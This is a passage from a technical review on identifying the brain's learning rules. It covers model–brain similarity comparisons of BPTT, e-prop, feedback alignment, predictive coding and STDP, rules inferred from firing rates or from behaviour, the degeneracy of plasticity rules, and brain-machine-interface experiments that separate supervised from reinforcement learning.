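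The rules look less alike on a third dataset, from a study published in 2007. BPTT matched the neurons as well as other neurons did (a distance of 0.395 against 0.401), while e-prop's distance was 0.442. The difference of 0.047 between the two rules is over three times the largest in the table, although the distances also varied more. Liu and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this difference.

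(The reaching networks also had a head start. Fifteen of their 16 inputs came from the monkey's own neural activity before the movement, so some of the resemblance may have come in with the inputs, whatever the rule.)

The method can distinguish some rules. Node perturbation adds random noise to the units' activity and uses the resulting change in loss to estimate the outside signal in e-prop's formula. Evolutionary strategies try random changes to all the weights, here 50 per update, and move the weights towards the changes that helped. Both ended further from the recordings than BPTT and e-prop at the same accuracy. Node perturbation uses the same eligibility trace as e-prop, and its estimate of the outside signal is about right on average, so noise in its updates probably explains its greater distance. If so, the distance may be a better measure of how noisy a rule is than of which error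 route it uses.

Liu and colleagues asked whether a biologically plausible rule can match BPTT, and e-prop comes close on two of the three datasets. They say they didn't design their method to identify the brain's learning rule, because several rules may produce similar activity.

### Four rules and an untrained network in human visual cortex

A series of papers from 2026 uses RSA to compare rules that differ much more. The first, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), trained a small image network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with each of four rules and compared the resulting networks with fMRI brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs of objects. fMRI measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

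Two of the rules are backpropagation and FA. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The network first adjusts its activity for ten steps to shrink the prediction errors, then changes each weight in proportion to the local error times the weight's input. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The effect fades exponentially with the time between the two spikes. Predictive coding and STDP trained only the three convolutional layers in their respective networks, and backpropagation trained the rest.

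An untrained network with the same architecture served as a control to measure how much resemblance comes from the architecture alone. This control is essential because a layer of random filters already responds to edges, colours and brightness.

The four rules came with different settings, as the table shows.

| Rule | How the convolutional weights change | Learning rate | Relative spread of starting weights | Test accuracy |
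|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Adam, with weight decay | 0.001 | 1 | 75.0% |
| FA | SGDM | 0.0005 | 2.4 | 38.8% |
| Predictive coding | local prediction errors | 0.0001 | 1 | 56.7% |
| STDP | spike timing | 0.0005 | 2.4 | 57.4% |

The backpropagation and feedback alignment networks differ in how errors are sent back, and also in optimizer, learning rate, starting weights and accuracy. The untrained network has the same starting weights as only the backpropagation and predictive coding networks, so it isn't a proper control for the other two rules. Liu and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights affected similarity more than the learning rule did, and this design doesn't separate those two effects.

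Another problem with predictive coding is that it barely changed the weights in the network's first and third layers. A follow-up by Leutenegger (2026), *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that backpropagation changed the first layer's weights by 29.4% of their starting size and the third layer's by 119.2%, while predictive coding changed the first layer's by 2.1% and the third layer's not at all.

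The next table gives the RSA scores for V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects. The V1 scores come from each network's first layer and the LOC scores from its third. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, and the follow-up tested them on images of that width and of the usual 224 pixels.

| Network | V1, 224 pixels | V1, 32 pixels | LOC, 224 pixels |
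|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | 0.045 | −0.003 |
| STDP | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| FA | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

These scores are very low, partly because each person saw each photograph only once. One person's V1 data correlates at only 0.051 with the average of the other two. Average brightness, a single number per photograph, scores 0.054, as high as the best network.

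At 224 pixels, the untrained network seems to score highest at V1, and every difference between conditions there is significant. At 32 pixels, it no longer leads backpropagation, and the order of backpropagation and STDP is reversed. At LOC, three of the four trained networks score significantly above the untrained one and the fourth, FA, is borderline, but no two trained networks differ significantly. Even the gains at LOC are hard to attribute to the learning rules. The predictive coding network scores 0.007 above the untrained one, but this score is from a third layer whose weights did not change in training, so the gain must come from earlier layers, normalisation or the ten steps of adjustment.

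Another paper in the series, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), followed the same four rules through training. It originally reported that backpropagation removed most of a network's resemblance to V1 within one epoch, while predictive coding and STDP preserved much more. This result came from a programming error. The predictive coding and STDP networks normalised their activity with averages from the test images, which cancelled the drift that the study was measuring, while the other networks used averages stored during training. The normalisation method was therefore a confound, because it varied with the learning rule and its effect looked like an effect of the rule. After the error was fixed, alignment with V1 fell over training by 0.040 for predictive coding, 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for STDP.

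### How the analysis chose the winner

The untrained network's lead at V1 depends on how the data are analysed. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) repeated the comparison with the backpropagation-trained network under 28 distinct combinations of distance measure and normalisation. The untrained network was significantly ahead in five, the backpropagation-trained network in nine, and neither in 14. In a second dataset, with eight people and 515 photographs, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under that dataset's standard normalisation.

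The cause is a response profile that all the photographs share. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to everything. Suppose each pattern is the sum of this fixed profile, multiplied by an amplitude $a_i$, and a part of size 1 that is specific to the photograph. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the profile, and the profile also has size 1,

$$\mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{a_i a_j}{\sqrt{(a_i^2 + 1)(a_j^2 + 1)}}$$

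Two photographs with amplitude 3 then have a dissimilarity of 0.1, and two with amplitude 1 have a dissimilarity of 0.5, although neither pair has anything else in common. The list of dissimilarities mostly reflects how strongly each photograph drives V1. Amplitude also dominates the untrained network's list, more than it does the trained network's, so the untrained network's list agrees with V1's. Subtracting the shared profile from the original data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leaving the profile in the second dataset gave the untrained network a lead of 0.116 there, and the lead appeared in all eight people.

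Regression isn't affected, because it fits a constant for every voxel that absorbs the profile. When Leutenegger used regression, backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network in both datasets. In the original dataset it also scored higher than FA, predictive coding and STDP at V1, by at least 0.018 and with every random seed. But the backpropagation networks had also learned their task best, and they were the only ones whose convolutional layers were trained with Adam, so the result can't be attributed to how backpropagation sends errors back through the network. A simple model that uses only local brightness and contrast scored higher than all the networks.

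Which network matches the brain best also depends on the recordings. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared the same kinds of network with single neurons in macaque V1. STDP scored highest, at 0.266, compared with 0.178 for the untrained network and 0.156 for backpropagation. These are corrected figures from one random seed. The macaques had looked at textures, so the change in the top-scoring network could come from the images, the species or the recording method.

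Training with backpropagation improves a network's match with object-selective cortex, and this is the most stable result in the series. It holds both when the analysis puts all the network's units on a common scale and when the second dataset is used. This is evidence that learning matters for the match with this region, but it doesn't favour any one learning rule over the others.

### Why classifiers can succeed where similarity scores don't

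Nayebi and colleagues trained a random forest that distinguished four learning rules using only the networks' activations. That doesn't contradict the results here, because the classifier compares networks with each other, while a similarity score compares each network with a brain. Two rules can produce different activity and still get equal similarity scores, just as two towns can both be 100 km from a third and 200 km from each other.

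The forest also used measurements from throughout training, while the brain comparisons mostly use the end state. Rules that reach similar solutions by different paths will look alike by the end. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Eilertsen and colleagues identified optimizers from the weights of single snapshots, and Oh and colleagues did so from the outputs of finished networks. Traces of training survive in the end state, at least in artificial networks, so some information about the rule must be lost in the measurement.

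Similarity measures remove much of the information the classifiers used. Among the activation statistics, the forest relied most on norms. If one rule produced activations twice as large as another's but otherwise identical, a classifier could separate the two perfectly, while Procrustes distance and RSA would give them the same score. Procrustes distance also removes each unit's average and ignores any rotation of the activity, which can change the median. RSA with correlations is affected by some rotations, but it ignores the order of the units and the overall strength of each pattern. Discarding this information makes sense when comparing a network with a brain, because firing rates are on a different scale from the network's activations and neurons have no counterparts in the network, but it also removes any trace of the rule in those quantities.

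What remains is reduced to a single score, in which activity with a large variance counts most. Suppose a network trained with one rule reproduces a part of the brain's activity that carries 0.1% of the variance, and a network trained with another rule misses it completely. This would change a distance of 0.400 to about 0.403, which is less than the variation of about 0.007 between networks trained with the same rule but different seeds. A classifier could learn from labelled examples to rely on this small part, but a similarity score uses no labels, and its formula fixes in advance how much each part counts.

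The score also reflects every other difference between the network and the brain. If the architecture or starting weights are wrong, the brain's true rule may not give the closest match, because an error in the rule can partly offset an error elsewhere. To measure how often this happens, one could replace the brain with an artificial network whose rule is known. The candidate networks would have a different architecture and different starting weights, and the test would be whether the true rule still gives the closest match. None of these studies reports such a test. Liu and colleagues did measure distances between their own networks, and found that networks trained with BPTT were closer to those trained with e-prop when BPTT's learning rate was ten times lower. A search that tried each rule at only one learning rate could therefore misjudge how well a rule fits.

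## Fitting a rule to recordings, and the problem of rules that fit equally well

Comparing trained networks with a brain can only favour a learning rule that someone has used to train a network. Another approach is to estimate the rule from recordings. Lim and colleagues did this in 2015 for part of the monkey visual cortex, using only firing rates. Later attempts with more flexible families of rules encountered degeneracy, where different rules produce the same observations, so a rule that fits the recordings well may still be wrong.

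### A Hebbian rule from firing rates alone

The recordings came from inferior temporal cortex (IT) while monkeys looked at images, some new to them and others they had seen many times. Brunel's *Dynamics of neural networks with learning rules inferred from data* reports 125 images of each kind per session. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate from 75 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. Most neurons responded less on average to familiar images than to new ones, but their strongest response was to a familiar image.

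To get from these rates to a rule, Lim and colleagues assumed that the change in the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is a product of two unknown functions, one for each neuron's firing rate:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = f(r_i)\, g(r_j)$$

When the same image appears again, the total input to neuron $i$ has changed by about

$$\Delta h_i \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_j \Delta w_{ij}\, r_j = f(r_i) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_j g(r_j)\, r_j$$

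The last factor is an average over all the sending neurons, so it is the same for every receiving neuron. The change in a neuron's input is therefore proportional to $f$, so anyone who can work out that change can find the shape of $f$ without observing any synapses.

The difficulty is that nobody recorded a neuron's response to one image both before and after the monkey learned it. The researchers got around this by matching ranks. Suppose a neuron fires at 2, 5, 8, 12 and 30 spikes per second for five new images, and at 1, 3, 6, 11 and 38 for five familiar ones. If learning preserves the order of the responses, a response of 2 became 1, a response of 12 became 11 and a response of 30 became 38. Senn and Sacramento (2015), in *Backward reasoning the formation rules*, write this step with the cumulative distributions of the two sets of rates:

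$$r_{\text{fam}} = P_{\text{fam}}^{-1}\big(P_{\text{nov}}(r_{\text{nov}})\big), \qquad \Delta h = \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{fam}}) - \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{nov}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the function that turns a neuron's input into its firing rate. $\Phi$ is also unknown, but if the inputs produced by new images follow a Gaussian distribution, it must be the function that turns that Gaussian into the observed distribution of rates.

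After a correction for feedback within the network, the inferred $f$ is negative at low firing rates and positive at high ones, so connections weaken onto neurons that respond weakly to an image and strengthen onto those that respond strongly. The firing rate at which $f$ changes sign is higher in neurons whose rates have a higher mean and a wider spread. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro predicted a rule of this kind on theoretical grounds in 1982. When the monkeys had to watch the images for small changes in brightness, the plasticity seemed to be stronger and to shift towards strengthening connections.

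### What the inference assumed

Rank matching is the assumption that matters most, because the recordings can't confirm it. In the five-image example, suppose the response of 12 had really risen to 38 and the response of 30 had fallen to 11. The two lists of rates would be the same, but $f$ would be positive at 12 and negative at 30. The method also assumes that the familiar images, when they were new, produced the same distribution of rates that new images produce now. Recording the same neurons while an image goes from new to familiar would test both assumptions. Senn and Sacramento note that the study did not include these intermediate stages.

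The Gaussian assumption seems less important. When Lim and colleagues repeated the analysis with other input distributions, the curves changed shape, but the crossover from weakening to strengthening stayed in the same place.

Half of the rule, the function $g$ that describes the sending neuron, remains unknown in any case, because it affects the data only through one average. Brunel's slides require only that $g$ have an average of zero over the distribution of rates and a positive average when weighted by rate. The first condition keeps the total strength of a neuron's incoming connections constant. Without it, the inferred rule weakened connections too much in simulations. To calculate how many patterns a network with this rule could store, Brunel had to choose a $g$, and he gave it the same shape as $f$. The capacity was about 0.6 patterns per connection onto each neuron, compared with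 about 0.8 for the best rule in the family he considered. This near-optimal result therefore depends partly on the assumed $g$.

The family of rules also has no term for an error signal, so the method could not have returned an error-driven rule. Senn and Sacramento point out that the result is still compatible with one. If the threshold in $f$ changes within about 10 milliseconds and represents a neuron's prediction of its own activity, the same formula becomes an error-correcting rule. The correlation between the threshold and the firing rates would be the same, so average firing rates can't be used to determine whether the cortex learns from errors.

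Extra information from the same kind of recording can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. Average rates don't show whether learning changed the connections within IT or those that bring signals into it. *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity* (Lim, 2019) used the time course of the responses to separate the two. Familiar images produced stronger oscillations as well as a broader spread of activity, which is evidence for changes in the connections within IT.

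### A generator, a discriminator and Oja's rule

Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023) studied a much larger family of rules in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*. They used only simulated data, so they knew the true rule and could check their answer against it.

The simulated network had three input neurons connected to a linear output. Its weights started at random values and changed for 200 steps under Oja's rule, the Hebbian rule with a term that stops the weights from growing without limit. Under this rule, the weights settle on the first principal component of the inputs, the direction in which the inputs vary most. The researchers drew 100 input patterns from a Gaussian distribution, held each one fixed for the whole run and recorded the output at every step. The method had to match only these output traces, which rise at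 first and then level off.

The method is a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator was a copy of the simulated network in which a small neural network replaced Oja's rule. This small network took the activity of the sending and receiving neurons and the current weight, and returned the change in the weight. The discriminator received output traces and learned to distinguish the real ones from the generator's. Training adjusted the small network until the discriminator classified the generator's traces as real. With this method, researchers don't have to decide in advance which features of the traces matter. It also matches the distribution of traces rather than individual traces, so random differences between trials shouldn't affect the rule.

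The learned rule reproduced the statistics of output traces held out of training, but its weights behaved quite differently from those under Oja's rule. The distance between the weights and the first principal component shrank to zero under Oja's rule but never did under the learned rule. The two rules also differed in which combinations of activity strengthened a connection and which weakened it.

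Ramesh and colleagues also trained one rule on traces with added noise and another on a network with 39 inputs instead of three. Both reproduced the traces of the original network, which they take as evidence that the method had captured the plasticity and not the disturbances. They also let the rule use more information, such as the average weight or the activity of every neuron, and in one version they started the search close to Oja's rule. Each version produced a different rule, and all of the rules matched the output. But when they restricted the family to the two terms of Oja's rule with adjustable coefficients, the method recovered Oja's rule.

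That control shows that the traces contain enough evidence to choose a rule from a narrow family. The ambiguity appears when the family becomes flexible, but only with a flexible family could one discover a rule that nobody had thought of. Lim and colleagues got a definite answer partly because they assumed the rule was a product of two functions, which avoided the ambiguity.

### The reviewers' objections

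The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*. Its editors called the method valuable but said the evidence for a general conclusion was incomplete.

One reviewer objected that the paper uses "degeneracy" in two senses. The researchers call two rules degenerate if their discriminator can't separate the traces, but their conclusions read as if no measurement could. A discriminator can also fail because the simulated dataset is too small, the family of rules too flexible or the training poor, and the reviewer suspected all three. The reviewer also found the fits in the figures unimpressive, and pointed out that Mehta and colleagues claimed to have recovered Oja's rule accurately in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*. They fit whole trajectories of activity by gradient descent, without a discriminator.

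The same reviewer gave a mathematical reason to think the rules might be distinguishable in principle. Oja's rule is a polynomial in the two activities and the weight, and no other polynomial takes the same values everywhere. Because the neuron is linear, the changes in its activity are polynomials too. Ideal data on either the weights or the activity would then identify the rule.

This is right if the data include the inputs and cover a wide enough range of them. With a single input, though, the output is always $y = wx$, so $xy$ equals $wx^2$. Oja's rule, $k(xy - wy^2)$, then can't be told apart from $k(wx^2 - wy^2)$, whose growth term doesn't depend on the receiving neuron's output. A second active input separates them. If both inputs and both weights are 1, the output is 2, and Oja's rule changes each weight by $-2k$ while the other rule changes it by $-3k$.

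Two of the reviewers noticed that the discriminator sees only the output. One expected few readers to think that a rule could be inferred from output alone, and the other remarked that experimenters know their circuits receive inputs and often record them. For two independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, Oja's rule takes the weights to (1, 0). If another rule took them to (0, 2), the output would have the same distribution under both rules, Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4. A discriminator that saw only these outputs couldn't tell the rules apart, but one that also saw the inputs could.

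| Measurement | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 4 | 4 |
| Output when the inputs are (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Output when the inputs are (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The outputs in the first row have identical Gaussian distributions, so no discriminator could separate the settled networks by their outputs alone. Anyone who also knew the inputs could separate them, because three independent input patterns and the matching outputs determine all the weights of a linear neuron with three inputs. Ramesh and colleagues had 100 patterns, so most of the degeneracy they found probably comes from withholding the inputs.

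The researchers compare their result with work on the nerve circuit that controls a crab's stomach, which produces the same rhythm in animals whose circuits have quite different properties. A reviewer replied that the crabs' circuits actually differ from animal to animal, whereas the differences between the learned rules reflect what an experimenter doesn't know. This reviewer thought the method would be more useful for designing experiments to distinguish the rules. The third reviewer added that the learned rules don't compute what Oja's rule computes, since their weights never reach the principal component. A network using a learned rule and one using Oja's rule would do different things for the animal, even if one neuron's output looked the same.

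*eLife* marks the preprint as not revised, and the reviews appear without a reply from the researchers. Ramesh and colleagues concede some of the criticism in their discussion. They say that Oja's rule is probably too simple to be realistic. They also say that more complex rules in larger networks might be easier to identify, though they think complexity is more likely to make degeneracy worse. They recommend studying whole families of compatible rules and looking for predictions that the members share.

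### Thousands of rules that keep a network stable

Confavreux, one of Ramesh's co-authors, has looked for such families in networks that are more like a cortex. Their neurons communicate by brief spikes and are either excitatory, making other neurons more likely to fire, or inhibitory, making them less likely to. Connections can run from either type to either type, so each candidate consists of four rules operating at once. *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference* (2023) describes the search, which simulates candidates, keeps those that meet a constraint, and narrows the set with further constraints.

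In *Memories by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) first filtered for learning rules that produced low, irregular firing like that of a cortex. They then compared the rules' effects with published experiments, including the one that Lim and colleagues had analysed. Whole regions of the space of rules reproduced the difference between responses to familiar and new images. Lim and colleagues had attributed that difference to changes in connections between excitatory neurons. The new result suggests that many combinations of changes, including some at inhibitory connections, could produce a similar difference.

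The degree of similarity matters, though, because Lim and colleagues based their inference on the full distribution of firing rates, and a network can respond differently to familiar and new images without matching that distribution. The distribution also makes it unlikely that changes at inhibitory connections were the main cause of the difference. As Senn and Sacramento explain, neurons with the highest rates fired even more for familiar images, while most others fired less.

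The latest version, *Memory by a thousand rules* (Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues, 2025), selected thousands of these four-rule combinations solely for robustly keeping the network stable. Simple forms of memory, such as responding differently to something new, were almost unavoidable in the selected networks. Most of the individual rules were unstable on their own.

*Memory by accident* (2025) explains the result with a simplified model. Many different sets of weights keep a network stable, and which set it reaches depends on its past inputs. For example, suppose a neuron with two inputs is stable whenever its weights sum to 1. A Hebbian rule might take the weights to (0.8, 0.2) if the first input has been active more often, and to (0.2, 0.8) if the second has. Both are stable, and someone who measured the neuron's responses could tell which input had been active more often. A rule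 can therefore produce memory without being designed for it. The effect grew with the size of the network and the number of rules operating together.

If familiarity arises that way, a brain area's different response to familiar images is very weak evidence for any particular rule. Stronger evidence has to come from details, such as which neurons change and by how much.

Searches that select rules for a task lead to a similar conclusion. *Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* (2026) describes families of rules, each with more than 2,600 adjustable parameters, that produce similar behaviour through very different formulas. But two rules that do the same job may still look different in a detailed recording. Most of this work shows that a network's function is not enough to identify its learning rule, and only the comparison with published experiments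 is direct evidence on whether recordings are enough.

Some properties of a rule can be identified even when the rule itself can't. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025) ran two searches from the same starting point on a familiarity task, changing only the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons. The searches ended at dissimilar rules, but in both, the parameters for terms that depend on only one neuron's activity were strongly anticorrelated. This could happen if a connection changes by $c_{\text{pre}}\,\nu_{\text{pre}} + c_{\text{post}}\,\nu_{\text{post}}$ and both firing rates stay near their averages, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other can then leave the total unchanged. The data would determine the weighted sum but not the individual coefficients.

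### Measurements that would break a tie

Measuring the weights would distinguish the rules in the case Ramesh and colleagues studied, because the learned rules and Oja's rule took the weights along visibly different paths. In a brain, this would require measuring the synapses of the recorded neurons, and a microscope image of many synapses doesn't by itself show which ones belong to those neurons. Recording the inputs is a partial substitute, but it works less well in a real circuit than in a linear model with three inputs, because a cortical neuron has thousands of inputs and electrodes will miss most of them.

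When rules make the same predictions for ordinary inputs, new inputs can help distinguish them. To separate the two coefficients $c_{\text{pre}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$, an experimenter could drive the sending neurons while keeping the receiving neuron quiet. Any remaining change would come from $c_{\text{pre}}$. If a flexible method has fitted several rules to the same recordings, an experimenter can simulate them all and look for the stimulus on which their predictions differ most.

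Another option is to perturb the plasticity itself. Harrington, Confavreux and colleagues (2024), in *Knocking out co-active plasticity rules in neural networks reveals synapse type-specific contributions*, switch off plasticity in simulated networks by type of connection. If one set of rules stores a memory mainly in connections between excitatory neurons and another stores it mainly in connections from inhibitory ones, then blocking plasticity in the first type should remove the memory in only one of the networks. However, most of the rules in *Memory by a thousand rules* are unstable without their partner rules, so the block might destabilise both networks and leave them hard to tell apart.

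### Rules inferred from choices

An animal's choices are much easier to record than its synapses. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) estimates a learning rule from the choices of mice learning a task from scratch. The mice had to turn a wheel to report whether a pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice on this task with a standard procedure.

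The model assumes that a mouse chooses right with probability

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{stim}}\, s + w_{\text{bias}})}}$$

where $s$ is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left. A mouse with $w_{\text{stim}} = 0$ ignores the pattern, and a mouse with a large $w_{\text{stim}}$ follows it reliably. After every trial the two weights change by an amount that depends on the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the reward. A neural network computes that amount, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A second version has a memory of earlier trials.

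These weights summarise how the whole animal turns a pattern into a choice, not the strengths of individual synapses. Many different changes in a brain could alter $w_{\text{stim}}$ by the same amount, so a rule for these weights constrains the rule at the synapses only indirectly.

The researchers tested the method on simulated learners that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule. In its simplest form, REINFORCE changes the weights only after a reward, in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice the learner made. A correct choice at contrast 0.5 moves $w_{\text{stim}}$ by 0.25 if the weights are zero, but by only 0.06 if $w_{\text{stim}}$ is 4. The fitted network reproduced this slowing, as well as the larger changes at higher contrast and the absence of learning after errors. Its accuracy improved with more data. When the simulated rule also depended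 on earlier trials, only the version with a memory recovered that dependence.

In other tests, when simulated animals used different rules from one another, the method returned a rule in between. Liu, Geadah and Pillow pool data from many mice because one mouse provides too little, so the fitted rule could be an average that no individual mouse uses. The method also did considerably worse when simulated learners multiplied the parts of their decision together, which the model doesn't allow.

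To test the method on real mice, the researchers fitted the rule to one group and used it to predict the choices of others. The table gives the total log-likelihood of those choices, and values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Model | Log-likelihood on held-out mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Flexible rule, current trial only | −60,360 |
| Flexible rule with memory | −59,892 |
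| REINFORCE, no reinforcement of errors | −68,532 |

The flexible rules improve on REINFORCE by a statistically clear but small margin, about 1% even for the version with memory. The REINFORCE model that Liu, Geadah and Pillow fitted to mice subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the best-fitting baseline is negative. If it is −0.2, a correct choice counts as 1.2 and an error as 0.2, so a mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat its mistake. Ruling out a negative baseline (last row) worsened the predictions by far more than the flexible rules improved them. The flexible rules, which had no built-in baseline, showed the same harmful learning after errors. They also changed the weights by different amounts for left and right, and the version with memory made larger changes after a run of rewarded trials.

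Degeneracy affects this method too. Fits from different random starting points gave similar likelihoods but somewhat different rules. The researchers therefore rely on the features that all the fits shared, much as Ramesh and colleagues recommend. This guards against errors that arise by chance in a single training run, but not against errors that all the fits share because the model is wrong.

The apparent learning from errors could be such a mistake. Liu, Geadah and Pillow mention that it might instead reflect forgetting or a tendency to repeat the last choice. Adding a pause after some errors might help separate a short-lived habit of repetition from learning, because the habit should fade sooner. Alertness might also explain the apparent effect of past rewards, since a mouse that is alert for part of a session may earn more rewards and learn faster without either causing the other. An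 experimenter could test this by randomly withholding the reward for some correct choices. Alertness would then at first be the same on average after rewarded and unrewarded correct choices, so any difference in how much the mouse learned from the next trial would have to come from the reward.

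## Experiments in which learning rules predict different changes

Randomly withholding a reward is informative because the experimenter decides when it happens, and the same kind of control can be used to test learning rules. An experimenter can set up a situation in which the candidate rules predict different changes and see which change occurs, rather than record whatever an animal's learning produces. Portes and colleagues, whose method needs no labelled examples, worked out such an experiment for two broad kinds of rule, supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

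### A cursor driven by neurons

A brain-machine interface records a set of neurons, often in the motor cortex, and uses their activity to move a cursor. The cursor's position is $y = Dh$, where $h$ lists the neurons' activity and $D$ is a matrix called the decoder. The experimenter chooses $D$ and therefore knows how much each neuron contributes to the cursor's position, whereas nobody knows this for an ordinary arm movement. The experimenter can also change $D$ abruptly, and monkeys then relearn to control the cursor, sometimes within a day.

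To relearn, the brain has to adjust the right neurons. If the target is $y^*$ and the error is $\epsilon = y^* - y$, gradient descent would send the signal $D^T \epsilon$ to the neurons. This is the weight transport problem in an acute form, because no plausible mechanism could tell the brain what the new decoder is at the moment it changes. Supervised learning has to rely on an internal model $M$, an estimate of $D^T$ that is bound to be somewhat wrong. In a simple network where an input $x$ reaches the recorded neurons through weights $W$, the update is

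$$\Delta W_{\text{SL}} = \eta\, M \epsilon\, x^T$$

This is feedback alignment (FA) with $M$ as the feedback matrix, except that the output weights $D$ can't adapt to the feedback because the experimenter holds them fixed. $M$ therefore has to resemble $D^T$ from the start. In simulations by Portes and colleagues, networks consistently learned to reach four targets if the cosine similarity between $M$ and $D^T$ was above 0.3.

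Reinforcement learning needs no internal model. The version that Portes and colleagues used is node perturbation, in which the neurons' activity includes random noise $\xi$, so that $h = Wx + \xi$. The only feedback is a reward $R = -|\epsilon|^2$, which the rule compares with its average $\bar R$:

$$\Delta W_{\text{RL}} = \eta\, (R - \bar R)\, \xi\, x^T$$

If the noise made a neuron more active and the reward was higher than usual, the weights change so that the neuron will be more active the next time this input appears.

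The next step is to predict how the activity should change. If different inputs are unrelated, the change for input $x$ is $\Delta W x$, which is proportional to whatever stands in front of $x^T$. Under supervised learning it therefore points along $M \bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the error without noise. For reinforcement learning, the noise moves the cursor by $D\xi$, so the reward is

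$$R = -|\bar\epsilon - D\xi|^2 = -|\bar\epsilon|^2 + 2\,\bar\epsilon^T D\xi - |D\xi|^2$$

The update multiplies this by $\xi$, and we want the average over many trials. The first term averages to zero because the noise does, and so does $\bar R$. The last term also averages to zero, because for symmetric noise every positive contribution has an equal negative one. Only the middle term is left:

$$\Delta h_{\text{SL}} \propto M\,\bar\epsilon, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{RL}} \propto C D^T \bar\epsilon$$

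$C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every neuron and independent between neurons, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and reinforcement learning follows the true gradient on average. It does so without using $D$, because the reward varies with a neuron's noise only if that neuron moves the cursor.

Suppose there are two neurons and a cursor on a line. The internal model is (0.6, 0.8), left over from an earlier decoder, but the new decoder is (1, 0), so only the first neuron now moves the cursor. To move the cursor by 1, reinforcement learning raises the first neuron's activity by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Supervised learning changes them in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, so when the first has risen by 1, the second has risen by 1.33, which has no effect on the cursor. The animal performs equally well either way, but the change in the second neuron's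 activity shows which kind of learning took place.

### From single changes to a flow of activity

Motor cortex activity unfolds over time, and its neurons influence each other, so a small change in the weights alters everything that follows. Portes and colleagues therefore simulated a recurrent network and looked at its flow field $F(h)$, the change in activity from one moment to the next when the activity is $h$. In a linear network, changing the recurrent weights by $\Delta W$ changes the flow field by an amount proportional to $\Delta W h$. Using the trials in the middle of learning, one can then predict the change under each rule:

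$$\Delta F_{\text{SL}}(h) \propto \Big(\sum_t M \epsilon_t h_t^T\Big) h, \qquad \Delta F_{\text{RL}}(h) \propto \Big(\sum_t C D^T \epsilon_t h_t^T\Big) h$$

Neither formula contains the recurrent weights, which nobody could measure in a monkey. To get the observed change, one fits a matrix $A$ that predicts each moment's activity from the previous one, once with trials from before learning and once with trials from after it. The observed change is $\Delta F_{\text{obs}}(h) = (A_{\text{late}} - A_{\text{early}})\,h$. The score for each rule is the average cosine between the observed and predicted changes over the $N$ recorded moments:

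$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta F_{\text{obs}}(h_n) \cdot \Delta F_{\text{pred}}(h_n)}{|\Delta F_{\text{obs}}(h_n)|\,|\Delta F_{\text{pred}}(h_n)|}$$

A cosine ignores length, so the unknown learning rate doesn't matter. This removes one of the settings that complicated the classifier experiment.

The simulated networks had 50 units and moved a cursor to one of four targets. After training them on one decoder, the researchers switched to another and retrained identical copies, one with supervised learning for 1,500 trials and the other with reinforcement learning for 15,000. When the internal model clearly differed from the new decoder, for example with a similarity of 0.5, the correct rule scored higher in both cases.

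Measurement noise lowers both scores, so only the comparison between them is informative, and the test can't reject both rules. It also can't separate reinforcement learning from any other rule that follows the true gradient, so it distinguishes only biased from unbiased learning. This distinction is still useful because a brain that has just been given a new decoder has few ways to learn without bias other than trial and error.

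### When the simulated test fails

The test stops working when the internal model becomes too accurate. In one simulation, the network improved $M$ while learning the task. The similarity between $M$ and the new decoder started at 0.5, and the test correctly identified supervised learning early on but not later. In the two-neuron example, an internal model of (0.95, 0.31) would give a cosine of 1 with the supervised prediction and 0.95 with the other, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy recording. An experimenter should therefore concentrate on the early part of learning and choose a new decoder that differs a good deal from the old one, but not so much that supervised learning won't work.

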